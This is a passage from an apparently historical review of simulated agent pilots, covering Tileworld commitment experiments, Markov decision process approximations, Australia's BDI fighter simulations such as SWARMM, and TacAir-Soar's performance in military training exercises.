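In Tileworld, the agent made the estimate by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that had probably opened since it last deliberated. It deliberated again if its intended hole was further away than the result. An agent close to its hole therefore waited for more new holes before deliberating. If the average distance is nine moves, for example, an agent four moves from its hole carries on until about three new holes have probably opened, or two if it is eight moves away.

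Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold agent, which never replanned partway through a plan, and a cautious agent, which replanned before every move. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. The bold agent did better than the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but the cautious one overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. Schut and Wooldridge say the bold agent did better in slow worlds because it makes sense to keep a plan when little is likely to change, but that explains little when replanning takes no time.

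When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell the most. The adaptive agent was now only about as effective as the bold one, but it made far fewer moves, which Schut and Wooldridge consider a success. For an aircraft, that would be an advantage only if fewer moves meant using less fuel, and aircraft also burn fuel while planning.

The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer, although one might expect slower planning to make an agent plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge argue that more happens during longer planning, so the finished plan is more likely to be out of date and worth checking sooner.

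The main weakness is that the experimenters told the agent how often holes appeared and kept that rate constant. Schut and Wooldridge acknowledged these assumptions were very demanding and proposed that the agent learn the rates itself. Nobody can give an agent flying a fighter a reliable figure for how often enemy aircraft will appear, especially on the first day of a war.

### How far from the best possible choice?

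These studies compared strategies only with one another, so they could not show how far even the best one fell short of the ideal. *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (Simari and Parsons, 2004) used a Markov decision process to measure this gap. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of step-by-step choices whose results are uncertain. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

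Solving the process produces a policy, a table giving the best action in every state. The standard method, value iteration, starts with rough values for the states and repeatedly improves them, using the rewards and the values of the states that might come next. An agent with a finished policy looks up its current state and takes the action listed in the table, so it never has to decide whether to keep or drop an intention.

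The difficulty is the size of the table. On a grid of *n* by *n* squares, the agent can stand in *n*² places, and each square may or may not contain a hole, which gives *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. A 3 by 3 grid has 4,608 states, a 4 by 4 grid has more than a million, and a 7 by 7 grid has about 10¹⁶. The 20 by 20 grid that Schut and Wooldridge used has about 10¹²³. According to Simari and Parsons, a direct solution is practical only for grids of up to four or five squares a side.

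They therefore used approximations. One version of the agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another used a "moving window", which solved four overlapping 4 by 4 grids covering the 7 by 7 area around the agent. They compared these with Schut's adaptive BDI agent, written in JACK. On a 7 by 7 grid, the best approximation, which tracked three holes, beat the BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent was far better when the world changed slowly, and no worse when it changed fast.

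The second result partly reflects what each agent could see. The BDI agent saw the whole grid, while the agent with the moving window saw three squares in any direction. Simari and Parsons called their work preliminary and their approximations crude. Their comparison shows that BDI agents gave up some decision quality to handle large worlds, but not how much they gave up in those worlds. The barrier Simari and Parsons met applies to exact tables, and later learned pilots avoided it by using neural networks trained to approximate a policy.

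### From holes to aircraft

Some military flying resembles Tileworld fairly closely. On a sea patrol, contacts appear at times and places the aircraft does not control, stay within reach for a while and then leave. The crew can visit only one at a time and must travel to each. The experiments suggest that a patrol agent should normally finish investigating a contact, but reconsider if that contact disappears or a nearer one appears.

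An agent tracking aircraft by radar sees much less than one in the simplified Tileworld. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) lists ways to classify environments, including whether the agent can observe the complete state, whether actions have certain results, and whether the world stays still while the agent thinks. The simplified Tileworld was difficult only in the last respect, and a hole that vanished from the agent's beliefs had really gone. When a contact vanishes from radar, it may have landed, flown behind a hill or turned so that the radar loses it. To apply the rule "reconsider when the target disappears", the agent therefore has to judge evidence, and whoever writes the plan has to decide how many missed sweeps count as a disappearance.

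A dogfight is further from the test world, mainly because an opponent can deliberately lure the agent away, which holes do not do. Once an enemy pilot notices that a simulated fighter always chases its target to the end, the enemy can use one aircraft to draw it off while another attacks. Making the fighter more cautious lets the enemy feint repeatedly so that it never completes an attack. Lucas and Goss observed that trainees already learned to predict simulated opponents, and a fixed reconsideration rule gives them one more pattern to find. Varying the rule at random may therefore help, though it would have been pointless against holes.

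How committed an agent should be also depends on whether its actions can be reversed. A Tileworld agent that sets off in the wrong direction can walk back, but a pilot cannot recall a missile, and turning away early may waste one that needs guidance from the aircraft's radar. The agent should therefore reconsider just before launch and be much more reluctant to do so afterwards, unless its own survival is at stake. A single boldness setting cannot express this, because the right degree of commitment changes from one step of a plan to the next. In the panel discussion, Pollack stressed that the designer of each PRS application specifies how beliefs, goals and intentions affect its reasoning. Milind Tambe, who worked on the rival Soar system, described commitment in Soar as a matter of writing conditions for ending each operator, Soar's nearest equivalent to a plan.

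Average scores can also hide fatal failures. An agent that missed a hole lost a few points and could make them up at the next one, but an agent flying a fighter loses the aircraft if it fails to reconsider when a missile is coming. The agent with the best average score could therefore still be the wrong one to fly, even if it rarely failed.

The time an agent spends thinking, which explains most of the Tileworld results, may matter less for simulated pilots than for real vehicles. A BDI agent picks from existing plans, which is usually quicker than constructing one. Pollack and Ringuette noted that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple. A simulation without people in it can also stop its clock while the agent thinks, so deliberation takes computer time but no simulated time. But a training simulator has to keep pace with its trainees, and a real aircraft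 keeps moving while its agent thinks. When Rao and Georgeff argued that agents need intentions, they assumed a world that changes at roughly the pace of the agent's calculations. Landing sequences fit that assumption. In a close turning fight, though, the situation can change within seconds, and plans may be only one manoeuvre long. An agent that plans one step at a time reconsiders after every step anyway, so the distinction between bold and cautious agents nearly vanishes.

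In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) tested a simulated robot that combined a BDI deliberator with a navigation system. The navigation system rated the adequacy of its current plan from 0 to 1 ten times a second. The robot had to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. When it found the main door of room A closed, adequacy fell to 0. The navigation system switched to a second door along a cluttered corridor, but adequacy recovered only to 0.2. The deliberator then sent the robot to room B first. When the robot came back, the main door was still closed and adequacy dropped again, but this time the deliberator had no alternative and kept its intention.

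The robot reconsidered when its plan was getting worse, which is a more general trigger than a list of particular events. The designers also added a short delay so that the navigation system could try to fix a problem before the deliberator intervened. But the deliberator could not recognise new opportunities, such as a shortcut through an open door. A fighter with the same design would miss an enemy who exposed himself while the fighter's plan was going well.

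Cariani, writing two decades after the Tileworld comparisons, concluded that existing reconsideration policies were either too specific to one task or required too much computation. Cariani proposed that the agent reconsider when an option that conflicts with its intention looks valuable enough on a single dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For a fighter, that dimension might be the distance to a new contact. This avoids calculating the full value of every alternative, but somebody still has to choose the dimensions and set the thresholds. In combat, the signals that are easiest for the agent to read may also be easy for an opponent to fake.

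## Australia's simulated fighter pilots, 1991–2008

Analysts at DSTO, the Australian defence laboratory, built agents to fly simulated fighters. A group there began looking for uses of artificial intelligence in 1989. One of its projects, described by Goss and Murray (1996) in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aircraft Systems*, replaced the tactical part of the laboratory's air combat software with BDI agents.

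### Detailed aircraft, missing pilots

DSTO used one program to study close combat, in which the opposing aircraft stay within sight of each other, and another for medium-range combat, where pilots rely mostly on radar. Both programs calculated in detail how height and speed affected each aircraft's flight, how reflections from the ground confused its radar, and how its missiles flew, but neither had an explicit model of a pilot. Instead, an analyst would discuss a tactic with fighter pilots, turn it into a decision tree and enter the tree as data for one scenario.

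Decision trees grow quickly. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions along every path has 1,024 endings, and adding an eleventh question to each path doubles that number. A second enemy adds questions about its range, heading and missiles. Goss and Murray wrote that very large trees were difficult to follow or modify, and that the problem was worse for fights between several aircraft, which interested analysts most.

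Testing was also difficult. Analysts could check the radar and missile calculations against experimental data, but they could gain confidence in the whole model only by comparing it with studies involving aircrew. DSTO's research had also found that success in combat depended critically on how well pilots judged the situation and worked together, which were among the things the programs handled worst.

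In 1990 DSTO asked four potential contractors how they would model a pilot's understanding of a medium-range fight. It divided the task into stages: detecting and classifying other aircraft, identifying them, inferring their intentions, assessing the threat, generating options and choosing one. Two contractors sent proposals, and DSTO funded both. Swinburne Institute of Technology wanted to model the mental processes themselves, so that simulated pilots could differ from one another as real ones do. The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, the Melbourne group behind OASIS, proposed an approach DSTO could apply sooner. DSTO gave the second proposal priority, and it led to the BDI pilots.

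### Dividing up the pilot's reasoning

In a 1992 paper reprinted by Goss and Murray, Lucas, Rao and colleagues described how they divided the pilot's work. *Situation awareness* means working out where the other aircraft are, what their pilots want and what they are likely to do next. *Tactics selection* means choosing a response, such as intercepting the enemy from one side or breaking away. The pilot carries out the choice through routine procedures, such as turning to a heading, holding a constant bearing to a target, keeping a set distance to one side of it, and firing and guiding a missile. These actions change the situation, so the pilot has to assess it again.

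The three parts fit a BDI agent well. Situation awareness supplies its beliefs, tactics selection picks a plan for the current goal, and the routine procedures are its lowest-level plans and actions.

The institute did not have the time or money to build all of this at first, so it began with choosing and carrying out tactics, because there were simple ways to imitate situation awareness. In the prototype, a coordinating agent gave each simulated pilot the range and bearing of selected aircraft only. This can reproduce a pilot who hasn't seen an enemy, but it works poorly for one who has seen an enemy and misjudged what it is doing.

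The prototype ran on PRS and had a small set of tactics and a very simple model of how aircraft move. Analysts could inspect the tactics on screen during the simulated fight.

Lucas, Rao and colleagues illustrated the approach with a plan for choosing an escape path, which an agent could use only when its aircraft was already evading an enemy. If the aircraft had no missile of its own in flight, the agent turned directly away. If it had one in flight and the enemy had also fired, the agent turned as hard as possible until the radar, which can swivel only so far, was about to lose the target. If the enemy had not fired, the agent held a constant angle to the enemy.

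An analyst who found this plan too crude could add steps to its diagram, without writing any Fortran, and run the fight again. The paper's revised plan also depends on the time left before missile impact. With less than 10 seconds left, the pilot makes the hard turn to the radar's limit. Between 10 and 20 seconds, the pilot spirals while keeping the radar locked on, and above 20 seconds, the pilot turns directly away.

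Lucas, Rao and colleagues claimed that analysts need not worry about such a change affecting other tactics, because each plan includes the conditions under which it applies. Their example gives some reason for caution, because the revised plan's context condition also requires the agent to have a belief about the time to impact. An agent with no missile in flight might have no such belief, and then the plan would not apply, even though one of its branches is meant for that agent. A default value would prevent this, but the analyst would have to think of it. Separating the plans keeps a mistake from spreading through the code, but a mistaken context condition can still leave a pilot with no applicable plan.

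### Joining the agents to PACAUS

The full system was SWARMM, the Smart Whole AiR Mission Model. Its pilots ran in dMARS, the successor to PRS. The Fortran model PACAUS continued to simulate the aircraft, weapons and sensors, and a separate graphics program displayed the battle in three dimensions. Goss (1997), *Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence in Defence Workshop*, includes two papers on SWARMM from a November 1995 meeting in Canberra, one by Murray and colleagues and the other by Tidhar, Murray and Steuart.

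Murray's team removed the PACAUS code that set priorities, coordinated teams and chose tactics for fighting beyond visual range. PACAUS had reached its tactical code through a subroutine call, so they could replace that with a call to dMARS. The two programs then worked together roughly as follows:

1. PACAUS moves the aircraft and missiles forward by one step of time.
2. Its sensor models work out what each pilot can detect. The readings may contain errors in range or angle, and different sensors may disagree, especially when the enemy is using countermeasures.
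3. The connecting software sends this information to the pilot's agent, which combines it into a picture of the situation.
4. The agent considers what will happen if it carries on as it is, and selects a plan if it needs to improve on that.
5. It sends back an instruction to continue or to change manoeuvre, and specifies the opponent if the manoeuvre depends on one.
6. PACAUS flies the manoeuvre.

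The physical model advanced in regular steps, while the agents reasoned in response to events. An agent on a long approach could therefore keep the same instruction for many steps, then respond when an enemy turned or fired.

Murray's team compared the agent to "the guy in the back seat" of a fighter, who works out tactics while someone else flies. PACAUS kept its routines for flying interceptions and fast one-against-one dogfights. This reduced the data passed between the programs and made the simulation less dependent on the speed of the agent software. Lucas, Rao and colleagues had defined "real time" for these agents as between one second and one minute, which is often too slow for a close turning fight. The BDI pilots therefore mainly handled long-range tactics. Analysts who wanted to change how the dogfights were flown still had to modify the Fortran code.

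The analyst could change much of the scenario between runs. A scenario description specified the number and types of aircraft, their equipment, the team structure and the tactics. Each pilot's briefing contained map coordinates, goals, team membership and one or more plan libraries. The analyst could therefore run the same aircraft with two different libraries to compare tactics, or against enemies whose libraries represented different opponents. The analyst could also replay a fight in detail from recorded files to see which tactics the pilots had used.

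Tidhar, Murray and Steuart wanted the simulated pilots to always behave the same way in the same situation. Where a pilot had to act at random, for example by turning left 80 per cent of the time, they wanted the proportions to hold over many runs. This repeatability makes it easier for an analyst who changes one tactic to attribute a difference in the results to that change.

Predictability is a drawback when people fly against the agents. Murray's team noted that pilots in existing simulators exploited predictable opponents, which contaminated study results. The team expected SWARMM's agents to be skilful and flexible enough to avoid this.

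### What the developers claimed and what they tested

DSTO intended SWARMM for testing and comparing the air force's tactics for fighting enemy aircraft. In 1995, Murray's team predicted that it would be more accessible to pilots, represent human decisions better, make tactics quicker to change and reduce the cost of maintaining software. They had tested it on one scenario, in which two defending fighters faced two attacking fighters and two strike aircraft. The purpose was to develop and check tactics for teams of up to four, and they were expanding the scenarios towards 40 aircraft. They did not report how often either side won, how fast the system ran or how closely the agents matched real pilots.

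Goss and Murray were more cautious about the early prototype. They considered its separation of tactics from physics significant progress, but wrote that analysts could not use the prototype until it had a better physical model, which PACAUS supplied. By 1999, Lucas and Goss described SWARMM as a success that had encouraged DSTO to build further agent simulations. DSTO's continued investment is stronger evidence of success than their praise, because the laboratory could have gone back to Fortran if the agents had not been worth the effort. It is still only indirect evidence about the quality of the agents' tactics.

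The libraries may also have become harder to change as they grew. Evertsz and colleagues, one of whom worked at DSTO, reported in 2015 that analysts of submarine warfare were planning their tactics with paper workflow diagrams and a general software-design notation before programming them in JACK. This approach had not scaled well as the code grew.

### Recognising what the enemy is doing

The institute's prototype had left out most of situation awareness, including the enemy's intentions. The simplest way to model combat without those intentions is to give every simulated pilot the positions and types of all the other aircraft and have it react to what it observes. Rao and Murray (1994), in *Multi-Agent Mental-State Recognition and its Application to Air-Combat Modelling*, thought this might be adequate for comparing tactics against a fixed enemy tactic. But real pilots also try to work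 out an opponent's plan, often with help from a briefing before the mission.

They proposed that an agent use its own plans to recognise the enemy's. In their example, two blue aircraft meet two red ones. In a *cut-off* intercept, a pair stays together and moves to one side of its opponents before attacking. In a *pincer*, the pair splits and approaches from both sides. The leading blue pilot wants to counter each manoeuvre with the other, so it needs to know which one the red pair is flying.

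The blue agent has four recognition plans, one for each version of the two manoeuvres. It runs them all at once because any of them might match. Each plan waits for both red aircraft to reach two successive ranges on the expected sides.

| First red aircraft goes | Second red aircraft goes | Blue concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Cut-off from the left |
| Right | Right | Cut-off from the right |
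| Left | Right | Pincer, with the leader on the left |
| Right | Left | Pincer, with the leader on the right |

If the red leader goes left and its wingman goes right, the third plan succeeds once both have passed the second range. The blue agent then adds the belief that the red leader wants to perform a pincer, drops the other recognition plans, and chooses a cut-off. If a more urgent threat appears during recognition, the agent can suspend its recognition plans and evade.

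The agent also has to be looking for a manoeuvre before it begins. Rao and Murray call this attentiveness. It saves computing time, since the agent considers only what an enemy is likely to do at that stage of the fight. But an agent that has not adopted the goal of recognising a pincer will miss one even if the right plan is in its library.

Rao and Murray stated that their method assumes the observer has correct and complete knowledge of the other side's plans. They also assumed that only a few plans would be worth considering at any moment. An observer with incomplete knowledge will still recognise some things but miss others.

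If a red leader goes left while its wingman flies straight on, none of the four plans can succeed, so all four wait. In Rao and Murray's algorithm, a recognition plan stays suspended until the expected event happens, or until a time limit runs out if the programmer has set one. The blue agent can still respond to other events, such as a missile launch, but the plan for choosing an intercept does not move forward. The agent has no category for unfamiliar moves, and may keep waiting while the aircraft get closer.

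If each red aircraft can go left, right or straight on, two aircraft have nine possible combinations of moves, and the four plans in this example leave five of them uncovered. Four aircraft have 81 combinations, without counting differences in height, speed or timing. A programmer can group many of these together, but each grouping is a judgement about which differences matter.

With a time limit, an endless wait becomes a failure, and the programmer could have the agent respond by falling back on a simpler plan. Rao and Murray's library already had a plan for choosing between a pincer and a cut-off without first identifying the enemy's manoeuvre. The limit is hard to set, though, because the agent will give up on a slowly developing pincer if it is too short and won't have enough time for the fallback if it is too long.

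A false match may be worse than no match. An enemy could fly a convincing pincer as far as the second range and then do something else, after the blue agent has concluded that it faces a pincer and started its response. Because the recognition plans check only for supporting evidence, the agent would need another plan to detect contrary evidence and correct the mistake.

The assumption of complete knowledge can hold in a simulation without human pilots, because the enemy agents also fly from plan libraries and the same laboratory may have written both sides. Analysts can then give the blue agents an accurate list of everything the red agents might do. This solves the recognition problem but can make a tactic look better than it would against an enemy whose plans the air force knows only in part. An analyst could test for this by removing some red plans from the blue agents' recognition library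 and seeing how much the results change.

Rao and Murray presented an algorithm and worked through an example, but did not measure how often agents recognised manoeuvres correctly. Tidhar and Paolo Busetta wrote demonstration software in 1996, but Lucas and Goss reported in 1999 that nobody had yet turned it into a robust, full-scale system. They also mentioned work by Goss and Pearce, whose program learned to recognise plans from recordings of people using a flight simulator. It could name parts of a pilot's plan while the pilot was still carrying it out. Learning from recordings can supply patterns that no analyst thought to write down, but only if pilots have flown them.

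Agents also had difficulty inventing responses to unfamiliar enemies. In the volume that Goss edited, Tidhar, Murray and Steuart listed 14 abilities that a simulated combatant should have. One was innovation, such as combining tactics in a way the pilot had never practised. They concluded that agent systems of the time could not do this, partly because nobody understood well enough how people invent responses and because the agents had to act in real time. The systems were also poor at combining raw sensor data and at representing emotions.

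### BattleModel and the exchange of agents for people

After SWARMM, DSTO's Air Operations Division developed BattleModel. Lucas and Goss described it as the basis for future studies in support of Project Wedgetail, Australia's programme to acquire airborne early warning and control aircraft. These aircraft use a powerful radar to watch a large area and direct fighters, so a simulation of their value needs to model the people who interpret the radar and give orders, as well as the fighter pilots. DSTO also used dMARS in a land combat demonstration.

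*Simulating Fighter Pilots* (Heinze, Papasimeon and colleagues, 2008) reviews a research programme that had been running since 1990. It describes four successful agent-based simulations and a wider range of research, including work on team reasoning, intention recognition, civilian behaviour in conflicts and the control of uncrewed aircraft. Like the earlier assessments, it was written by people who had taken part in the work, but it does establish that DSTO's agents had moved well beyond a laboratory prototype and that DSTO had used them in practice for years.

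DSTO built two simulations to help advise the Australian Defence Force on maritime surveillance and patrol. In the first, BDI agents made the tactical decisions. The second kept the same simulated environment but replaced the agents with screens and controls so that air force crews could make the decisions. *Interchanging Agents and Humans in Military Simulation* (Heinze, Goss and colleagues, 2002) reported that adding people to a system designed for agents was easier, in both design and programming, than adding agents to a system designed for people.

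SWARMM's design suggests why replacing a software agent with a person can be easier than the reverse. To connect an agent, the programmers had to specify what information each pilot received and what instructions the pilot could give. They could then show the same information to a person on a screen and turn the person's actions into the same instructions. A system built for people may leave much of this unstated. A crew member can read a crowded display, notice that something looks odd or shout across the cabin. Before software can replace that person, somebody has to work out what the person was noticing and turn it into data.

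Adding people still took work. In 1995, Murray's team expected to have to restructure PACAUS to get the full benefit of human participants, although they thought they could patch it for one or two. People also need displays they can follow and enough time to respond, whereas a simulation with only agents can run faster or slower than real time. Heinze and colleagues' conclusion is good practical advice, but it is based on experience with their own systems, and they did not measure how much effort the approach saves.

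The exchange also let analysts test the plan library by giving a crew and an agent the same patrol and comparing their decisions, which a battle between agents did not allow. If the crew reacts to a contact that the agent ignores, either the crew has made a mistake or the agent lacks a plan. Goss and Murray had said that only comparison with aircrew could give confidence in a combat model, and a shared environment makes that comparison much easier. But crews were not freely available to researchers, so analysts could test only a small share of the situations that agents might meet in thousands of automated runs.

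## TacAir-Soar and how it differed from BDI pilots, 1992–1999

While DSTO was connecting BDI agents to its Fortran models, researchers at the University of Michigan, the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon were building simulated pilots with Soar, a general-purpose system, instead of a BDI system. They began in 1992 with ARPA funding and named their pilot TacAir-Soar.

The Australians needed repeatable behaviour for comparing tactics, whereas ARPA wanted simulated pilots that could replace people in training exercises, flying with and against real aircrew. The Soar team therefore judged its pilots by how closely they behaved like human ones. A TacAir-Soar pilot could fail its mission and still count as a success if a good human pilot might have flown the same way.

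### How Soar chooses what to do

Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the 1980s as both a tool and a theory of human thinking. Its key hypothesis, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), is that regularities above the level of neurons are enough to capture how the mind works. Soar therefore represents most knowledge as symbols. Researchers still use it, and the University of Michigan's list of Soar publications includes a 2024 paper on decision-making for groups of uncrewed vehicles.

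A Soar agent keeps a description of its current situation, called the *state*, and stores its lasting knowledge as if-then rules. It acts by choosing *operators*. An operator can be as small as switching the radar to another mode or as large as flying a whole mission. In the version of the 1990s, the cycle ran as follows:

1. New sensor readings enter the state.
2. Rules that match the state propose operators.
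3. Other rules add preferences, for example that turning left is better than turning right.
4. A fixed procedure, the same in every Soar agent, weighs the preferences and selects one operator.
5. Further rules apply the operator by changing the state or sending a command to the aircraft.
6. When a rule detects that the operator has done its job, Soar ends it and selects another.

Soar simultaneously fires every rule whose conditions hold, then chooses among the operators. It withdraws a preference when the conditions behind it no longer hold.

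Sometimes the agent cannot go on. The rules may propose several operators without enough preferences to decide between them, or the selected operator may be too large to carry out in one step. Soar then has an *impasse*, and it opens a subgoal in which the agent works on the problem with a fresh set of operators. If one of those is also too large, it opens a further subgoal. TacAir-Soar relied on this all the time, because nearly everything a pilot does is part of something larger. A fighter that has just decided to intercept an enemy might have this chain of operators:

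```
fly the mission
  intercept the enemy
    use a missile
      reach a firing position
        gain lateral separation
          turn to a new heading
```

Lateral separation is the fighter's distance to one side of its opponent's flight path. The fighter tries to get about ten kilometres of it, partly to leave room to turn back for a second attack. Once it has that distance, Soar ends the "gain" operator and the turn beneath it, and selects an operator that maintains the separation. The four operators above stay in place. If the fighter reaches a firing position first, Soar ends that operator and everything below it.

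The Soar team chose this structure as a compromise. A detailed plan for the whole interception would become useless when the enemy turned, but a pilot who only reacted would overlook consequences beyond the next move. The agent therefore commits to an outline, such as attacking from the enemy's right, and drops it if the situation changes enough. The team cited Bratman, Israel and Pollack for the idea that an outline should narrow later choices. The BDI agents also drew on their work.

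### From rules to a pilot

By early 1995, after about two years of work, TacAir-Soar had some 1,700 rules and 200 operators. *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (Jones and Laird, 1997) reported more than 4,500 rules and 400 operators. In the final account of the project, Jones reported about 5,200 rules, 450 operators and 130 goals. The rules came from interviews with pilots and from military documents.

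These counts are hard to compare with the size of a BDI plan library because a BDI plan keeps its trigger, context condition and steps together. Soar uses separate rules to propose, apply and end an operator, with an average of about a dozen rules per operator. A programmer can therefore add one rule that influences many operators without editing any of them, but reading a whole tactic requires collecting its rules from several places.

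ModSAF, the American semi-automated forces program, handled the flying for TacAir-Soar, much as PACAUS did for the Australian agents. An interface gave each agent roughly the information a pilot would get from the cockpit, as numbers and symbols. For example, an agent received its altitude as a number and didn't have to read a picture of a dial. It sent back commands such as a desired heading or speed, and ModSAF worked out how to move the control surfaces.

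ModSAF called each simulated pilot in turn and waited for it to finish, so one slow pilot delayed the whole simulation. The team limited each pilot to one decision per cycle. In 1995 a single workstation could run four pilots and keep them within plausible human reaction times 94 per cent of the time, but only 75 per cent of the time with six. The simulated pilots could also react too quickly, because the program did not model the time a person needs to move an eye or turn a knob. Often this did not matter, since a radar might take two to ten seconds to refresh its picture. In other cases the team added delays.

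The team devoted much of its remaining effort to saving computer time. At first the rules calculated the geometry of every radar contact, such as the collision course, and recalculated it whenever anything moved. The team moved this arithmetic into the interface, which it had written in C, a faster language. The system still slowed down as contacts multiplied, so the team had the agent assign each contact a low, medium or high level of attention, and the interface calculated only what that level required. The system also slowed down when an aircraft turned hard to defend itself and lost several radar contacts at once, because the agent then had to estimate where each was going. The team gave the agent a command to create a false radar blip, which the interface moved along the expected path.

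Jones and Laird were surprised that changes made to speed up TacAir-Soar also seemed to make it more human, since people too concentrate on a few contacts and use instruments to reduce mental work. They concluded that TacAir-Soar was a plausible model of how expert pilots reason. The evidence for this is thin, because military experts watched the aircraft's manoeuvres, weapons and radio calls but did not see the reasoning behind them, and the paper reports no comparison with the thinking of real pilots. The work did reveal at least one gap in the team's knowledge. The programmers spent a few days designing a bomb-aiming calculation for the interface before military experts told them that combat aircraft already had one.

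### A target that turns

Jones and Laird illustrate the design with a fighter that has decided to shoot down a target using a Sidewinder, a short-range missile. The agent breaks the goal of destroying the target into using weapons against it, and then into firing the Sidewinder. Information moves upwards as rules turn radar readings into conclusions about headings and ranges. How far a new reading travels up the chain depends on how much it changes.

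If the target changes its heading slightly, the agent may not need a new attack heading. After a larger turn, a rule calculates a new heading, and the agent adjusts its course but keeps its goals because a Sidewinder can still reach the target. If the target turns further, another rule may find that it is out of the Sidewinder's range, and a third may then propose the longer-range Sparrow. The agent changes its weapon but still intends to destroy the target. If the target turns away to defend itself, the agent has to reassess much more of the situation and may switch to a tactic that takes advantage of the target's retreat.

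Soar's rules keep testing the whole chain, so a change at any level can remove whatever depends on it. The simple BDI interpreter described earlier tested a plan's context condition only once. Soar's programmers still had to decide how large a turn should count at each level. If the threshold is too low, the agent recalculates constantly, and if it is too high, the agent responds late.

Contacts that disappear need different treatment because the rules have no readings to test. The team described a fight between two pairs of aircraft, closely based on its simulation runs, in which one agent flies a full circle to escape a missile and loses the other three aircraft from radar partway round. When three blips appear at the end of the turn, they might be the same aircraft or three new enemies. The agent estimates how long it was without radar contact, projects where each aircraft should be, and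 concludes that the blips are most likely the same aircraft. The simulator could have supplied the answer, but the team withheld it because a human pilot would have had to work it out.

### STOW-E, STOW-97 and RoadRunner

In early demonstrations, TacAir-Soar fought expert human pilots, but the organisers restricted the number of aircraft and the manoeuvres the humans could use. The first less controlled test was Simulated Theater of War, Europe (STOW-E), from 4 to 7 November 1994. It linked about 2,000 entities at 19 sites in the United States and Europe, including real F-18s that broadcast their positions to the network. TacAir-Soar flew missions on all four days and more than once shot down people flying simulators. Its developers believed it was the first artificial intelligence system to take a direct part in an operational military exercise.

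The 1997 exercise, STOW-97, mainly tested scale. Jones counts 722 sorties (flights by one aircraft) in 48 hours, or about 15 an hour. Over 95 per cent of them flew, and software or hardware faults aborted about 3 per cent. This is strong evidence of reliability for a system that had to supply every US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise, but the percentages do not measure how well the pilots fought.

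In RoadRunner 98, held from 13 to 17 July 1998, the agents worked much more closely with people. The US Air Force ran the exercise across several states to prepare aircrew for deployment, and its research laboratory at Mesa, Arizona, was one of the main sites. The only human pilots in the strike formations flew four F-16 simulators at Mesa. TacAir-Soar flew the additional F-16s, which attacked enemy air defences and airfields. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, count over 200 sorties, while Jones gives 174 missions. Both figures could be right if some missions involved more than one aircraft, but neither account reconciles them.

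Nielsen was president of Soar Technology, the company that was bringing the agents into military use, and the paper is enthusiastic about them, though it reports some faults, such as jerky flight corrections that only showed up in the detailed graphics of the Mesa simulators. As evidence that people could hardly tell the agents from humans, it describes a trainee who lost his flight leader in the confusion, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft and followed it for some distance until a controller corrected him. This shows that the agent's flying, seen from outside, was believable for a few minutes to a pilot who was probably looking for any friendly F-16.

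### Which surprises the pilots could handle

TacAir-Soar's existing rules were enough to handle some surprises. Jones reports that F/A-18s received new orders to attack ships and carried them out. TacAir-Soar had been built to accept orders in flight, so it could treat the ships as a new target for a type of mission its rules already covered. In another case, an aircraft broke off its attack to fight and then resumed the attack. Programmers did not have to foresee that sequence, because separate rules covered fighting, attacking and choosing between them.

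A few months after RoadRunner's trainees had gone home, a demonstration called COYOTE 98 produced a similar case.

 

In one demonstration, a human pilot led a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice, using software that turned speech into text messages. The pilot's wording was imprecise, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When the pilot ordered it to turn to heading 270, it asked for an authentication code and held its course, because the written procedure for that theatre required pilots to verify unknown orders. After the pilot gave the right code, it turned and rejoined. In the same demonstration, aircraft on two bombing runs broke off their final attacks because simulated clouds and dust hid the target.

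TacAir-Soar's voice communication was weak at first. Its agents exchanged messages in fixed templates taken from real radio calls, and Jones and Laird wrote in 1997 that this failed with people, because no human keeps to the official phrases in combat. The software had improved by COYOTE 98, where Nielsen and colleagues found that a new pilot could lead the agents into a fight after about five minutes' training, though pilots still had to learn the agents' vocabulary.

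Other surprises fell outside the rules. At STOW-E, missile batteries that the developers did not know existed shot down some of their aircraft, and human pilots free to fly as they liked behaved in unexpected ways. In Jones's account, human controllers sent aircraft off on a vector, a heading to follow until further orders, and then forgot about them. The aircraft obeyed and flew out of the battle area. A human pilot would eventually have called the controller. One more rule would have made the agents do the same, but nobody had anticipated that a controller might forget an aircraft.

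The services that simulated missiles and identified aircraft also failed at times, and the simulated pilots could not cope. Interviews and doctrine were unlikely to prepare them for this, because an air combat expert can describe what to do when a missile misses but has no reason to mention a computer failing to simulate the missile.

In RoadRunner, human pilots were supposed to escort the strike aircraft and keep enemy fighters away. When the escorts failed, the TacAir-Soar aircraft had to fight their own way to the target. In the first two days they shot down more aircraft than the trainees did, but they were too busy chasing fighters to do their main job. If the aircraft sent against the air defences turned aside, ground fire would probably destroy the strike aircraft behind them, and the enemy airfield would survive and launch more fighters.

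The trainees had caught up with the agents by the third day, and by the end of the week the strike aircraft almost always reached their targets. Nielsen and colleagues credit the improvement to the trainees and mention no change to the agents' rules. Each decision to fight may have been reasonable for the individual aircraft, but the agents seem to have been poor at judging when the mission mattered more than fighting the next enemy aircraft. That judgement is harder for an expert to express as a rule than a manoeuvre is.

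### Soar and BDI pilots compared

Milind Tambe, one of TacAir-Soar's builders, matched the two approaches term by term in the panel discussion that Georgeff and colleagues published. The examples in the last column come from the interception above.

| BDI term | Counterpart in Soar | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Part of the current state | The enemy is turning away |
| Desire or goal | Goal, including any subgoal that an operator opens | Reach a firing position |
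| Intention | Selected operator | "Intercept the enemy" |
| Commitment strategy | Conditions for ending an operator | Stop when the enemy is destroyed or driven off |

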